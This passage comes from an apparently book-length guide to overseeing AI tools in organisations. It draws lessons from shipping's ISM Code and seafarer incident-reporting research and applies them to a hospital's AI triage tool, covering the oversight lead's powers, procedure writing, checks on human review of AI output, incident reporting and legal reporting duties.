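The lead should also be able to suspend the tool across the whole hospital group. Suppose the lead discovers a bad update on a Friday evening but has to wait until Monday morning for approval to act. Over those five twelve-hour shifts, the four departments see 400 urgent patients. At the error rates used earlier, and if no nurse stops the tool first, the delay would cause about 64 more patients to be ranked too low. Wrongly suspending the tool would cause about four extra errors.

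A lead with this power who fears blame for accidents, but not for delays, may suspend the tool too readily. The hospital group can limit this risk by having the accountable executive review each suspension within a day or so and decide, with written reasons, when to restart the tool. The lead could then stop the tool quickly without taking over the job of running it.

The lead also needs a budget, so that the executive who bought the tool cannot prevent an independent test by refusing to pay for it. A modest fund would cover tests, outside advice and some of the clinicians' time for reviewing cases. Managers should not use it as an excuse to leave all safety costs to the lead.

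Few people will know both emergency medicine and machine learning well. For a triage tool, the hospital group should probably appoint a clinician and give that person regular access to an independent data specialist. A clinician is more likely to recognise a dangerous ranking and to have the nurses' trust, just as a former captain has an advantage when questioning ships' officers. For a bank's fraud detection tool, a fraud investigator might be the better choice.

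The lead's contract should forbid dismissal or any other penalty for raising safety concerns in good faith. A contract can't stop a manager from quietly withholding a promotion, so the managers whose tools the lead monitors should have no say in the lead's appraisal or pay. Removing the lead could also require the board's approval. The IMO panel heard similar suggestions that the Code should make the DPA independent of senior management and give the post reasonable protection. The hospital group should also check that its liability insurance covers the lead. These protections shouldn't cover a lead who ignores warnings or does the job badly.

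The lead also needs direct contact with the people who use the tool. The lead should visit departments both day and night, and speak to nurses without their managers present. Notices beside the screens should give the lead's name and a phone number that somebody answers at any hour. Confidential reporting lines can add to this contact, but a nurse is more likely to mention something slightly odd to someone she has met.

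### Checking whether the lead has any power

A deployer should have the appointment checked at least once a year by someone independent of both the lead and the accountable executive. That person should look at records and talk to people, not just read the job description.

| What to examine | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Objections the lead raised | None in a year, or none that changed a decision |
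| Requests for money, staff or tests | Refusals without reasons, or no reply |
| Access to top management | Meetings repeatedly cancelled, or no private time with the board |
| Contact with staff | Night nurses don't know who the lead is |
| Availability | A test call at 3 a.m. goes to voicemail |
| Power to suspend the tool | The lead asked permission first, or has never practised using it |
| Workload | New tools arrive but the lead's hours stay the same |

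The lead's objections reveal the most. Suppose the lead raised 12 in a year, and managers changed their decision after five, rejected four with written reasons and never answered three. The five changes show that the lead has some influence, and the four rejections may have been sensible. The three unanswered ones deserve the most attention, because the Herald's captains also got no answer to their requests.

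The reviewer should count the objections and look at what they were about. A lead might win five arguments about the wording of a training leaflet and lose the only one about delaying an update. Timing also matters, because an objection could hardly have changed anything if the lead first heard of the update after managers had signed the contract.

A year without objections from the lead is as hard to interpret as a year in which no nurse stops the tool. The reviewer could choose two or three decisions that plainly affected safety, such as a new use for the tool or a cut in clinicians' review time, and ask the lead privately what he or she thought of them. If the lead had doubts but did not voice them, the reviewer should ask why. If the previous lead has left the organisation, the reviewer should call that person too.

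## Writing procedures that match the work

An AI oversight lead who visits an emergency department at night may find nurses using the triage tool differently from how the hospital's manual describes. Shipping companies have had this problem for as long as the ISM Code has required written procedures. Managers tend to blame careless crews, but researchers put more of the blame on manuals that don't fit the work and on companies that treat a completed form as proof that someone did the task.

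### How paperwork and practice come apart

The gap opens in stages, some better evidenced than others. It can begin with a near miss. One company's representative told IMO's 2024 panel that managers ashore then have to show what they have added to the SMS or the checklist. A new check is quick to write and shows that the office has responded. Only this representative described the pressure to add something, but seafarers complained about the likely result. One wrote that the SMS had "grown out of all proportion" to its purpose, and another mentioned a 29-page familiarisation form.

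The people who write the manuals often work ashore and write for the whole fleet. A port State control inspector told Anderson that crews had helped to complete very few of the manuals. A master from New Zealand described a container ship whose manuals came entirely from the office and made it very hard to find anything. When the crew reported faults in the procedures, nothing changed, because the person handling the reports had written the procedures and saw nothing wrong with them, so the crew stopped reporting. That person was also the designated person ashore, whom the crew should have been able to turn to when the office was unhelpful.

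Crews then run short of time. The IMO panel asked seafarers what needed improving, without mentioning paperwork. Of the 273 who answered, 27.5 per cent (about 75 people) complained of too much paperwork. Some thought the forms made ships more dangerous by adding to fatigue.

People short of time fill in forms in whatever way will satisfy an auditor. Office staff ashore do this too. One seafarer described managers who, before an audit, reviewed months of safety meetings within minutes of each other.

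Managers take completed forms as evidence that the ship is safe. "Good quality paperwork reflects a well-run ship", one of them told Bhattacharya. Tidy forms give the office no reason to change a procedure that doesn't work. If an accident follows, managers can easily conclude that the crew ignored a sound procedure, and add another check.

### Two well-regarded tanker companies

Bhattacharya saw most of these stages for himself. Between 2006 and 2009 he studied two tanker companies with offices in Europe. He interviewed 20 people in the offices for about an hour each, then spent 49 days at sea on four of the companies' ships. There he interviewed 67 seafarers, usually for an hour and a half, and kept a diary of their daily work. Port officers detained the two companies' ships much less often than the industry average, and major oil companies carried cargoes on them.

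The managers believed their SMS was robust and covered every kind of shipboard operation. They insisted on standard procedures because they could not see what happened on a distant ship and the whole crew changed every few months. They blamed accidents mainly on seafarers who did not follow the SMS, and their remedy was more training and checking. In one programme, senior officers watched their juniors at work and sent notes on their behaviour to the office. One company's safety manager, who also audited its ships, said that checking documents was "the only thing I do".

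The seafarers, however, all said that skill and experience, not the SMS, kept the ship safe. Officers regarded checklists as reminders at best. A chief officer said that the SMS listed the checks to make before cleaning a tank, which everyone already knew, but gave no help when something went wrong, as it did every day.

On all four voyages, officers spent several hours a week on forms, often in the evening or while on watch. They filled in some long after the event and falsified others. Bhattacharya saw a second officer on watch complete the planning forms for a passage the ship had already finished.

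These seafarers were willing to use written instructions. On one ship the engineers had their own manual, which dated from before the company managed the ship. It set out maintenance jobs step by step, with diagrams of the pipes and a list of hazards earlier engineers had met. The engineers kept it up to date themselves and used it instead of the official SMS.

Bhattacharya found that seafarers were too worried about their jobs to tell the office that its procedures were poor. Most worked on short contracts, and a bad remark in an appraisal could stop them getting the next one. Ratings, the seafarers below officer rank, were the easiest to replace, and they kept quiet in safety meetings to avoid seeming "loud and disobedient". A superintendent who visited the ships wondered whether their silence came from poor English, lack of training or the character of people from their countries.

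Distrust made this worse. Managers doubted that crews were able or willing to follow the SMS, so they gave crews little say in it. Crews suspected that managers were looking for someone to blame, which also discouraged them from reporting incidents. Bhattacharya traces both problems to weak regulation of seafarers' employment and the near absence of trade unions on board.

His account of the forms is strong evidence because he watched officers fill them in. His conclusion that the Code had effectively failed calls for more caution. He meant that crews took no real part in managing safety. He did not show that the ships had more accidents, and each of the four had a safety record at least as good as its company's average. He also had no ships with permanently employed crews to compare, so his explanation relies on what seafarers told him and on earlier research in other industries.

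### Insecure jobs or unsuitable manuals?

Anderson's survey gives Bhattacharya some support. In every company where he judged the Code was working well, employees tended to stay, especially seafarers. The chief executive of a Scandinavian shipping company told him that agency crew did not always take the company's goals to heart, since they would leave after a few trips.

Other research suggests that the manuals themselves are a problem. *Evaluation of the Ism Code in the Finnish Shipping Companies* (Lappalainen, Kuronen and Tapaninen, 2012) reports interviews with 94 people, mostly seafarers, in 2008 and 2009. Most of them approved of the Code, but many said that instructions were too detailed and did not match the work. Some felt that a complicated manual left no room for common sense.

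Finnish seafarers strongly resisted the Code at first because they felt it insulted their professional skill, but their resistance weakened over the following decade. Some interviewees credited shorter, easier-to-use manuals, though younger seafarers had also learned about safety management at college. We can't tell from interviewees' opinions which mattered more. Finnish crews may also have had more secure jobs than the crews Bhattacharya met, but neither study tested whether that explains the difference.

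Vandeskog (2015), whose work the IMO panel summarises, did fieldwork on eight ships over two and a half years. Most of the seafarers who took part had a negative view of their ship's SMS, and many considered it an imposition. Vandeskog called this a "legitimacy crisis". The main reason was that the seafarers could not see how the particular rules they had to follow would make anyone safer or healthier.

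The two explanations complement each other, because an unsuitable procedure gives people a reason to work around it and an insecure job gives them a reason to hide the workaround. A hospital can rewrite a bad procedure within weeks, but it may not hear that the procedure is bad if the nurses who use the tool are agency staff hoping for another shift. It should ask agency nurses about the procedure separately and keep their answers from whoever books their shifts.

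### Why companies write more than the Code asks

The Code does not require a long manual. Shipping companies could already manage safety with fairly simple documents before it became binding, and two industry bodies published guidelines that show how to arrange a simple set of documents for the Code. Most of the excess documentation therefore comes from the companies.

Kongsvik and Størkersen (2014), cited by the IMO panel, found that seafarers in Norwegian shipping considered the SMS too rigid and unlike their real work. Batalden and Sydnes (2015), also cited by the panel, offer one reason why companies write such systems. They interviewed 18 people in the industry and found that outside auditors checked compliance mainly by inspecting documents. Some companies responded by shaping their SMS to suit the audit instead of making it more effective.

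A recognized organization told the panel that some companies regard a written procedure as a barrier against a risk, even though it protects nobody unless people understand it and carry it out. Other companies bought a ready-made system. According to Lappalainen and colleagues, Anderson found that this typically left a ship with a large volume of documents and many irrelevant checklists.

Fear of legal claims may be another cause. One seafarer complained that forms had become a means of "blame, personal liability or corporate protection". A thick manual can fail badly as protection. Anderson describes a High Court judgment in London in which the judge severely criticised the operator of a ship, the Eurasian Dream, for procedures that were voluminous yet inadequate and inappropriate. The state of the documents contributed to the finding that the ship was unseaworthy.

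None of this evidence shows how much each cause contributes, but any of them could affect an organisation that uses AI. It can buy a ready-made set of AI policies in an afternoon, and its lawyers and auditors may prefer 60 pages to six.

### Records of work and rest

The clearest case of false paperwork at sea is the record of working hours. International rules set maximum hours of work and minimum hours of rest for seafarers, and each ship keeps a record to show that it complies. The IMO panel cites a World Maritime University study, *A culture of adjustment* (2020), as evidence that seafarers widely falsify these records.

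In a follow-up, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) compared results from a campaign in which port State control officers paid special attention to hours of work and rest with a worldwide survey of 4,860 seafarers. Compliance was 90 per cent or more based on the inspections, but between 11.7 and 16.1 per cent based on the seafarers' answers.

The two sources measure slightly different things, since inspectors look mainly at a ship's records and seafarers describe their own hours. Overworked people may also have been keener to answer the survey, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. If 90 per cent of seafarers really worked within the limits, those who did not would have had to be about 47 times as likely as the rest to answer for the survey to show only 16 per cent within them.

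Other evidence supports this. In a 2015 survey of 1,026 seafarers by Andrei and colleagues, around 30 per cent reported working more than 69 hours a week. A port State control official told the IMO panel that he or she had never found a ship whose own records showed anyone exceeding the limits. Of the 273 seafarers who wrote answers for the panel, 14 described falsifying records.

One of them said that if a busy port call pushed the crew's hours over the limit, the record went "red" and the company said the crew had organised the job badly. An honest entry would therefore get the crew into trouble without giving them any more sleep. All the groups the panel interviewed said that the minimum crews flag States approve are often too small for the real work on board. Stricter record-keeping can't solve that problem, because the same few people would still have to do the work and fill in one more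 form.

### What written procedures are good for

Shorter manuals are not always safer. In 11 of the 65 accidents the panel examined, the ship lacked a written procedure it needed, and this contributed to all 11. In another case, several documents on emergencies and firefighting contained wrong or incomplete information.

Crews had failed to follow written procedures in 26 of the 65 accidents, more than twice as many. Because of how the panel chose its reports, neither figure shows how common the problem is across shipping. The larger figure also doesn't settle the argument between managers and crews, because seafarers may ignore a procedure out of carelessness, because it doesn't suit the ship, or because they haven't been given the hour it would take.

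The Finnish interviews also show that good documents had made clear who does what, especially in an emergency. Uniform instructions helped new people settle in and made it easier to move between a company's ships. This supports one argument of Bhattacharya's managers, who wanted standard procedures because their crews kept changing.

An organisation should therefore write down what people can't safely work out on the spot. That includes rare emergencies, tasks that several people must coordinate, and anything a newcomer would get wrong. An experienced nurse may well need a page on what to do when the screen goes blank at 3 a.m. with 30 people in the waiting room, but she doesn't need one on how to read a ranking from it.

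### Writing procedures for an AI tool

The IMO panel recommended making procedures specific to the ship and involving seafarers in developing and reviewing the SMS. It also recommended a usability approach, which means checking whether the intended users can achieve their goals with a document in the conditions where they will use it. The method below extends these ideas to AI by inference, and no study has tested it on AI tools.

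Before anyone drafts a procedure for the triage tool, someone who knows emergency nursing should watch nurses use it for several shifts, including at least one night shift. The observer should ask the nurses what they do when a ranking looks wrong or a patient can't answer questions. Nurses will behave as the manual says if they think the observer is assessing them, so the observer should leave names out of the notes and not share the notes with the nurses' managers.

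The people who use the tool should then write the first draft. Two experienced nurses and one newcomer would be a good group, because the newcomer will notice what the others take for granted. A doctor and someone from IT can correct their mistakes. The hospital has to give the nurses paid time for this. A manager at one shipping company told Anderson that involving sea staff had slowed the work but was worth the effort.

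Four departments can share one manual. Nurses may move between them, so the rules for stopping the tool and ranking patients by hand should be the same everywhere. Each department can add one page of its own details, such as where it keeps the paper forms and who is in charge at night.

Next, nurses who did not help write the draft should test it. The hospital could simulate a failure of the tool and ask five nurses to switch to manual ranking using only the draft. If four manage it within three minutes and the fifth can't find the paper forms, the group should change the page or move the forms rather than send the fifth nurse on a course, which would leave the problem in place for the next person.

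The group should then keep only the checks that could reveal a fault somebody would act on, and work out how long each one takes. Suppose a department sees 100 patients in a shift, and managers respond to an incident by adding a check that takes 20 seconds per patient. That uses 33 minutes of nursing time every shift. After six such incidents, the added checks take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Nobody would have approved that much at once, and nurses who don't have the time will tick the boxes without looking.

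Changing the equipment is sometimes a better response to an incident than adding a form or a check. The warning lights that the Herald's captains requested would have taken much less of a busy officer's attention than another form. If nurses sometimes enter a temperature in the wrong units, the hospital can first ask for software that rejects impossible values, rather than requiring nurses to confirm the units every time.

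Finally, each new check should have an end date. When managers add one after an incident, they could set it to lapse after six months unless a named person renews it and gives a reason, ideally that the check has caught a problem. For example, a daily comparison of rankings might be useful for a few weeks after a supplier's update but have little value by the following spring.

This rule could remove procedures that the hospital still needs. A procedure for a rare emergency may go unused for years and still save a life, so the hospital should renew emergency procedures based on drills. It must also keep any check the law requires. After removing any other check, it should watch its samples of ordinary cases for a while, in case the check had been preventing errors that nobody recorded.

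### Signing off AI output

Many organisations ask a person to review what an AI system produces before anyone relies on it. Of all the records an AI deployer keeps, the record of these reviews is probably the most likely to become false, because it has the same weaknesses as the record of seafarers' hours. Someone else decides the reviewer's workload. An honest record would show that the reviewer had broken the rules. A signature looks the same whether the reviewer studied the output or glanced at it. Most outputs may also be good, so a reviewer who stops checking can go for weeks without any visible consequence.

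Simple arithmetic can expose the problem. Suppose the hospital group buys a tool that drafts letters to patients' family doctors, and one of its doctors signs off 400 drafts in an eight-hour day. Even without a break, that leaves 72 seconds for each. If a proper check against the patient's notes takes five minutes, the doctor can have properly checked at most 96 of the 400 letters logged as reviewed, or 24 per cent.

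Checking all 400 letters would take 33 hours and 20 minutes, or five doctors working the same hours. If the hospital can't provide five doctors, it should stop claiming that a doctor reviews every letter and decide which ones most need a review.

Suppose that 12 of the 400 drafts contain a serious mistake, and that a proper check always finds it. A doctor who checks 96 drafts chosen at random will find about three of the 12. Now suppose that 60 of the drafts change a patient's medication, and that these include six of the mistakes. Checking all 60 takes five hours, which leaves three hours to check 36 of the other drafts, chosen at random. The doctor now finds six or seven mistakes in the same working day. The random checks are still worth doing, because they show whether the hospital was right to think that drafts with no medication change are less risky.

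About half the mistakes would still go out. The hospital has to decide openly whether it can accept that, and if it can't, it should use the tool for fewer letters. It should also mark the 304 unchecked drafts as unchecked, which is much more useful than collecting 400 signatures because the family doctors who receive those drafts will know to be careful.

The hospital can also test whether reviews are genuine. The software can log how long each letter was open, but a reviewer can leave a letter open without reading it. A better test is to add some letters with known mistakes to the queue and stop them before they go out. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 over a month is probably checking the letters properly, but if the reviewer catches only five, a signature is little evidence that a letter was checked.

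Reviewers should know that the hospital does this, and when a result is poor, managers should first ask whether the workload is too high. The seafarers who falsified their hours had learned that the office would blame them for an honest entry. Reviewers will learn the same if the hospital disciplines the first doctor who admits to checking only 96 letters. Reviewers who are paid by the letter or hired a month at a time have even more reason to keep signing letters they haven't checked.

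If a reviewer approves 5,000 drafts without changing any, planting a few mistakes would show whether they still read the drafts. A reviewer who has 72 seconds to do a five-minute job doesn't have the support that Article 26 will require for people who oversee high-risk systems.

### Rules that fit a small organisation

A small organisation can't run the safety system of a large one, and if it copies the documents anyway, they are likely to sit unread. When the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) introduced new safety management system requirements for all domestic commercial vessels on 1 June 2025, it tried to avoid this by including a simplified version for smaller and less complex vessels.

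The authority also adjusts who does the job to the size of the operation. According to AMSA's *Designated persons*, the owner of a small operation may also be its master and its designated person. A larger company with a fleet should generally choose somebody ashore, and one with a very large fleet may need several people. How available the designated person has to be to the crew depends on the type of operation, and is not necessarily day and night. But even a small operator should not give the role to someone without a continuous view of the work, such as a casual master.

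A small deployer could follow the same pattern. For example, in a practice with two dentists that uses software to mark possible decay on X-rays, one of the dentists can be the AI oversight lead, though a temporary dentist should not have the role. Since the practice closes at six, nobody needs to answer a telephone at night.

One page of procedures might be enough. It would require dentists to study each X-ray before looking at the software's marks, and explain how to turn the software off and whom to call at the provider. The dentists could note the software's mistakes in a shared file and spend half an hour a month reviewing ten past X-rays.

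This arrangement lacks an independent check. On a small boat, an owner who is also master and designated person has nobody above them to appeal to, and a dentist who bought the software and oversees its safety is in the same position. Two practices could swap ten anonymised X-rays every three months, which would cost little and might reveal a habit neither dentist had noticed.

Size alone is a poor guide to how much safety management an organisation needs, and AMSA rightly considers complexity too. A firm with two employees might use software to decide on loans for 50,000 applicants a year, and one bad setting could harm thousands of people before anyone complained. Such a firm needs much more than a single page of procedures. If it can't afford the checks its decisions require, it should make fewer decisions with AI.

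## Reporting incidents and near misses

An organisation can improve its procedures only if it learns what goes wrong. In shipping, most of this information has to come from crews, and the ISM Code requires companies to collect it. Researchers largely agree that crews withhold much of it, but disagree about the main reason. An organisation that deploys AI can expect the same reluctance. Some of its failures will also go unnoticed, so it needs a second source of information to compare with the reports.

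### From report to correction

Under section 9 of the Code, outlined earlier, a report leads to an analysis and then to a correction. Suppose a crew finds that a lifeboat's engine won't start by hand. The crew reports the fault to the office, which finds the cause and arranges a repair, and the company checks engines of the same type on its other ships.

Section 9 sets no deadline for any of this. It also does not protect the person who reports, or require the office to tell the crew what it did. Under IMO's 2008 guidance on near misses, which is only advisory, companies should state when they will guarantee confidentiality and freedom from punishment.

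IMO guidance defines a near miss as a chain of events that would have led to a loss if not for luck (Vepsäläinen and Lappalainen, 2010, *Utilization of Incident Reporting in the Finnish Maritime Industry*). For example, a sailor has had a near miss if he walks away from a spot just before a crane drops its load there. IMO wants companies to study near misses because they can have the same underlying causes as real losses.

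That reasoning goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who argued in the 1930s that minor and serious accidents have the same kinds of causes. Vepsäläinen and Lappalainen point out that other researchers widely contest this. A company still has good reason to investigate the crane, but it can't assume that fewer small slips mean a lower risk of losing the ship.

### How much goes unreported

The Finnish interviews described earlier, with 76 people from seven shipping companies and 18 officials, showed that ships typically sent the office a few written reports a year. Some sent only one to three, while others sent 20 to 30. One inspector found it hard to believe that so little had happened. Lappalainen, Vepsäläinen and two colleagues also published an article on reporting in Finnish companies in 2011.

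Lappalainen (2016), in *Finnish Maritime Personnel's Conceptions on Safety Management and Safety Culture*, also describes audits he observed. On one ship, the logbook recorded an event that the crew should have reported to the company but had not. Crews admitted without embarrassment that they seldom reported anything, and the auditors did not treat the low number of reports as a non-conformity.

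Most of the reports concerned technical faults. One master recalled a blackout that was reported as a technical defect but happened because the engine-room crew were exhausted. An office that believed the report would have repaired the equipment without addressing the crew's exhaustion.

Published estimates of the missing share vary, partly because they measure different things. Researchers who compared the accident records of several flag States with a commercial database estimated in 2011 that roughly half of all ship accidents went unreported. Their upper estimates for individual States ranged from 14 per cent of accidents reported to 74 per cent. Yogendra Bhattacharya (2019), in *Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting*, cites under-reporting rates of 59 to 70 per cent in shipping and 50 to 96 per cent in health care. (This Bhattacharya is a ship's captain, not the researcher who studied the two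 tanker companies.)

Near misses are harder to count because they leave little evidence. *Towards a Safety Learning Culture for the Shipping Industry*, by Kirwan, Bettignies-Thiebaux and colleagues, reports 19 interviews with seafarers and accident investigators from 13 countries. One experienced interviewee guessed that 10 per cent of near misses get reported "if you are lucky".

### Why crews stay silent

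Fear of losing work is the best-known explanation for the gap between reporting policy and practice. Syamantak Bhattacharya, who did the tanker fieldwork, gives it as the main reason in *Sociological factors influencing the practice of incident reporting* (2011).

Several of the people Kirwan and colleagues interviewed agreed. "Convince me I won't be punished, and I'll report", one seafarer said. Another interviewee said that most crew had six-month contracts and that companies did blacklist people. Investigators sometimes arrived to find that the company had already sent the person involved home.

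Xue, Tang and Walters (2021), in *Decoupled implementation*, asked whether managers wanted the reports at all. They studied two Chinese companies that run chemical tankers. One researcher interviewed 14 managers and 55 seafarers and spent 45 days on four ships.

The managers described a no-blame policy, but they also regarded a ship that reported no problems as well run, and crews acted on that view. Before sending a written report, senior officers usually telephoned their ship's superintendent, a manager ashore, who guided them on the wording. When one crew reported a lifeboat engine that would not start by hand, the superintendent told the captain to check the problem thoroughly before reporting it. An engineer took this as a hint that the crew should not have reported it.

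Managers especially disliked written reports of defects that would be expensive to fix. One engineer said the office would ask whether it should scrap the ship to eliminate the problem.

Outside inspectors unintentionally made this worse. One inspector had marked down a ship for having no deficiency reports, but crews also learned that having many reports led to closer inspection. They therefore reported harmless cases, such as flour left on a fire-fighting station in the galley.

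The study shows convincingly how a company can have a good reporting policy and still discourage reports. It covers only two companies, so it can't show how common this is. Xue and colleagues make the plausible but untested argument that other kinds of ship probably do no better, because chemical tankers face stricter inspections than most.

Finnish inspectors suspected that crews did not bother to report an event if it had caused no damage, and doubted that fear was the main problem. A deck officer told Lappalainen that reports disappeared into a "black hole", and others complained that replies and repairs took too long. Crews often discussed an event openly and fixed the problem themselves without writing anything down.

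These explanations call for different remedies. Quick replies can show people that reporting isn't pointless, but people who expect to lose the next contract need a promise of protection. A hospital with permanent and agency nurses probably needs to offer both.

### Bonuses and quotas

Some companies pay safety bonuses that discourage crews from reporting injuries. Finnish seafarers said that bonuses for having no injuries had kept minor ones out of the records. At the Chinese companies, one accident could reduce the safety bonus of everyone on board, and at one of them that bonus made up a tenth of a seafarer's pay. During one voyage, a roller tore off a motorman's thumbnail. He went to hospital at the next port, but the ship did not report the injury because the crew expected managers to blame a breach of procedure and cut the bonus. As a result, the company never learned that fatigue had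 caused the accident.

Other companies demand a minimum number of reports. One of the Chinese companies required two near-miss reports from every ship each month, and neither company let a ship report a case that another ship had already reported. Crews ran out of ideas and made cases up. The rule against repeats also hid recurring problems, which are the ones a company most needs to know about.

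Yogendra Bhattacharya used records from a company with more than 50 ships to test whether quotas for hazard reports make ships safer. The company required 30 reports per ship each month until 2017, when it raised the quota to 40 and added a financial reward for the ship that reported the most.

| Average per ship | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported | 222 | 518 | 971 |
| Near misses reported | 28 | 30 | 31.8 |
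| Incidents | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

Incidents fell as hazard reports rose under the quota, but the ships that reported more hazards did not have significantly fewer incidents than the others in any of the three years. The fall may have had another cause, such as the company replacing eight older ships with five newer ones. Some crews may also have filled the quota by leaving the reporting to a junior member. On one month's sheet from a ship's deck department, a single cadet had recorded nearly 40 hazards and the senior officers had recorded none.

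This is good evidence that a company can greatly increase its reporting without an obvious gain in safety, but it does not prove that the reports were useless. Each year's analysis covered 50 ships, too few to detect a modest benefit reliably, and ships with more hazards have more to report.

### What seems to help

For her thesis, *Safety culture and safety management within the Norwegian-controlled shipping industry*, Oltedal (2011) sent 1,574 questionnaires to 83 tankers and dry cargo ships and got 1,262 back from 76 of them. The survey covered reporting, and the thesis includes an article on the subject that she wrote with McArthur. Crews reported more often where they had better safety training and received feedback on their reports, and less often where they felt that the office put efficiency first.

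The survey's 80 per cent response rate makes it stronger than most in shipping, but it compared crews at a single point in time. It therefore can't show whether feedback encourages reporting or well-run companies simply do more of both. Giving feedback takes little effort, so a deployer needn't wait for better evidence before starting.

Confidential schemes let crews report incidents without going through their own company. CHIRP Maritime, run by a British charity, takes reports from seafarers. Its staff know who the reporter is and can ask questions, but they remove identifying details before they publish the lessons. A fully anonymous scheme protects reporters better but makes follow-up questions impossible.

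ForeSea, a voluntary scheme for Swedish and Finnish shipping, takes its reports from companies' designated persons and stores them anonymously. It held about 3,000 reports in 2014, according to Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Near Miss Reporting*. Because the reports come through companies, the scheme can't include anything crews didn't report to their company.

There is little evidence that confidential reporting schemes prevent accidents. Published lessons show that some people are willing to report, but not whether ships became safer as a result. Some schemes are hardly used, and one interviewee told Kirwan and colleagues about an anonymous scheme that had been used once in 17 years. A confidential channel is worth adding to ordinary reporting but is a poor replacement for it.

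Aviation relies on a "just culture", in which people do not face punishment for honest mistakes. EU aviation law protects staff whose actions fit their training and experience, but not those guilty of gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts. Kirwan and colleagues say this has certainly helped make aviation the safest form of transport, but do not measure its effect. All their interviewees thought that prosecuting seafarers discouraged reporting, yet only half believed shipping was ready for a similar law.

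Some surveys are more encouraging. *Study of the Effectiveness of Maritime Risk and Deficiency Reporting* found that reporting was well established in Finnish companies and that crews took an active part, although only 34 seafarers and nine designated persons responded. *Ship Safety Officers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Near-Miss Management Systems* (Hasanspahić et al., 2023) found that most officers surveyed were satisfied with their ship's system but still thought that near misses were under-reported.

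### A reporting process for a deployer

The steps below apply this evidence to the hospital group with four emergency departments and an AI triage tool. They are inferences, and no study has tested them on AI.

Seafarers told the Finnish researchers that the Code's reporting categories were unclear. A hospital can avoid this by defining what staff should report and giving them examples from their own work.

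| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | The tool, or the way people used it, contributed to harm or to a wrong decision about a patient | The tool ranks a man with a heart attack as non-urgent, and he waits three hours |
| Near miss | The same could have happened, but something prevented it | A nurse notices the low ranking and moves him up the queue |
| Hazard | A condition that could cause either | The tool treats a missing blood pressure reading as normal |

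The hospital should offer several ways to report. Each ranking could have a button beside it for busy nurses, and staff with an urgent problem could phone the AI oversight lead. Since Finnish crews talked freely about events they never wrote down, the lead should also accept spoken reports and write them up. The hospital also needs a confidential channel outside the department, and one for patients and their families. No report should need a manager's approval. Managers may add comments but should not be able to change the original.

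To protect staff who report, the hospital should promise in writing not to punish honest mistakes, and should list the exceptions. For doubtful cases, Kirwan and colleagues describe a "substitution test", which asks whether someone else in the same situation might have made the same decision. People who know the work should apply the test, and the nurse's manager should not decide alone. For agency nurses, the promise must also cover future bookings. Nobody's pay should depend on how many reports a department makes.

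The lead should sort reports by severity, considering what could plausibly have happened as well as what did. The man with the heart attack could have died if a nurse hadn't spotted the error, so his case is as urgent as an injury. The lead might look within an hour at cases like his, within two days at errors that could only have caused a longer wait, and once a week at minor annoyances.

In any serious case, IT staff should use the same shift to copy the log entries that the contract covers and a record of what the nurse saw on the screen. Without these copies, nobody may be able to reproduce the error if the provider replaces the model the following week.

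The investigator should first ask why the nurse's actions made sense to her at the time, then run the same data through the same version of the model and search the logs for other patients with the same pattern. Investigators on ships can rarely do this. A single report about a missing blood pressure reading might lead the hospital to 60 similar patients, some of whom may still need a call from a doctor. The investigator should then recommend a correction and return a month or two later to see whether it worked.

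The lead should tell the provider about any fault that could affect other customers, even if no law requires it and the contract doesn't mention it. The lead also needs a list of the authorities to notify, with deadlines and phone numbers, so that nobody has to look these up after a death.

Anyone who reports an incident or near miss should get a personal reply within a week, even if the investigation has only begun. Each month the lead could publish one page on what staff reported and what changed. The page should also cover cases where the hospital decided to do nothing and explain why, so that a nurse who disagrees with the decision at least knows that somebody read her report.

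### Legal duties at the end of 2026

Most deployers in the EU have no duty to report incidents under the AI Act yet. When Article 26 starts to apply, a deployer will have to immediately inform the provider, and then the other parties described earlier, of a serious incident involving a high-risk system. This duty will not cover near misses, because the Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

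Providers of high-risk systems will have fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents under Article 73. The deadlines have no practical effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk have the same postponed starting dates.

Developers of the most powerful models already have to report some incidents. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These duties do not apply to a hospital that only uses such a model.

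Older laws matter more to the hospital for now. If an AI system exposes patients' records, data protection law applies. If the triage tool counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must report serious incidents, and national law may require the hospital to report them too.

| Who reports | What | Deadline | In effect in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk AI system in the EU | Serious incident | Immediately | No; from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
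| Provider of a high-risk AI system in the EU | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure disruption | No; same dates |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk in the EU | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Yes |
| Developer of a frontier model under California law | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
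| Organisation responsible for personal data in the EU | Data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Yes |
| Medical device manufacturer in the EU | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat | Yes |
| Hospital in the United States | Death or serious injury that a medical device may have contributed to | 10 working days | Yes |

The fixed deadlines are outer limits and generally run from when the organisation becomes aware of the event. A hospital whose night staff don't know whom to tell can lose several days before anyone responsible hears of it.

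### Public databases of AI incidents

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents from public sources. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find incidents in the news. AIAAIC, an independent project, keeps another collection.

Incident databases can help organisations work out what could go wrong. Before buying a triage tool, a hospital could search them for the product, the provider and similar tools, then ask the provider how it would prevent each failure the search turns up.

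These databases are a poor guide to how often AI fails. They depend heavily on journalists, who are more likely to hear about a chatbot that insults a customer than about a patient who waited too long. Near misses rarely make the news, and the databases don't record how many times people used a system without trouble. Finding no incidents involving a tool is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

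A scheme like ForeSea for hospitals, letting them share anonymised reports about the same tool, would fill part of this gap. It would still miss anything staff had not reported to their own hospital.

### Finding what staff can't see

Even honest and well-protected staff may have nothing to report, because each wrong output from an AI system can look reasonable by itself.

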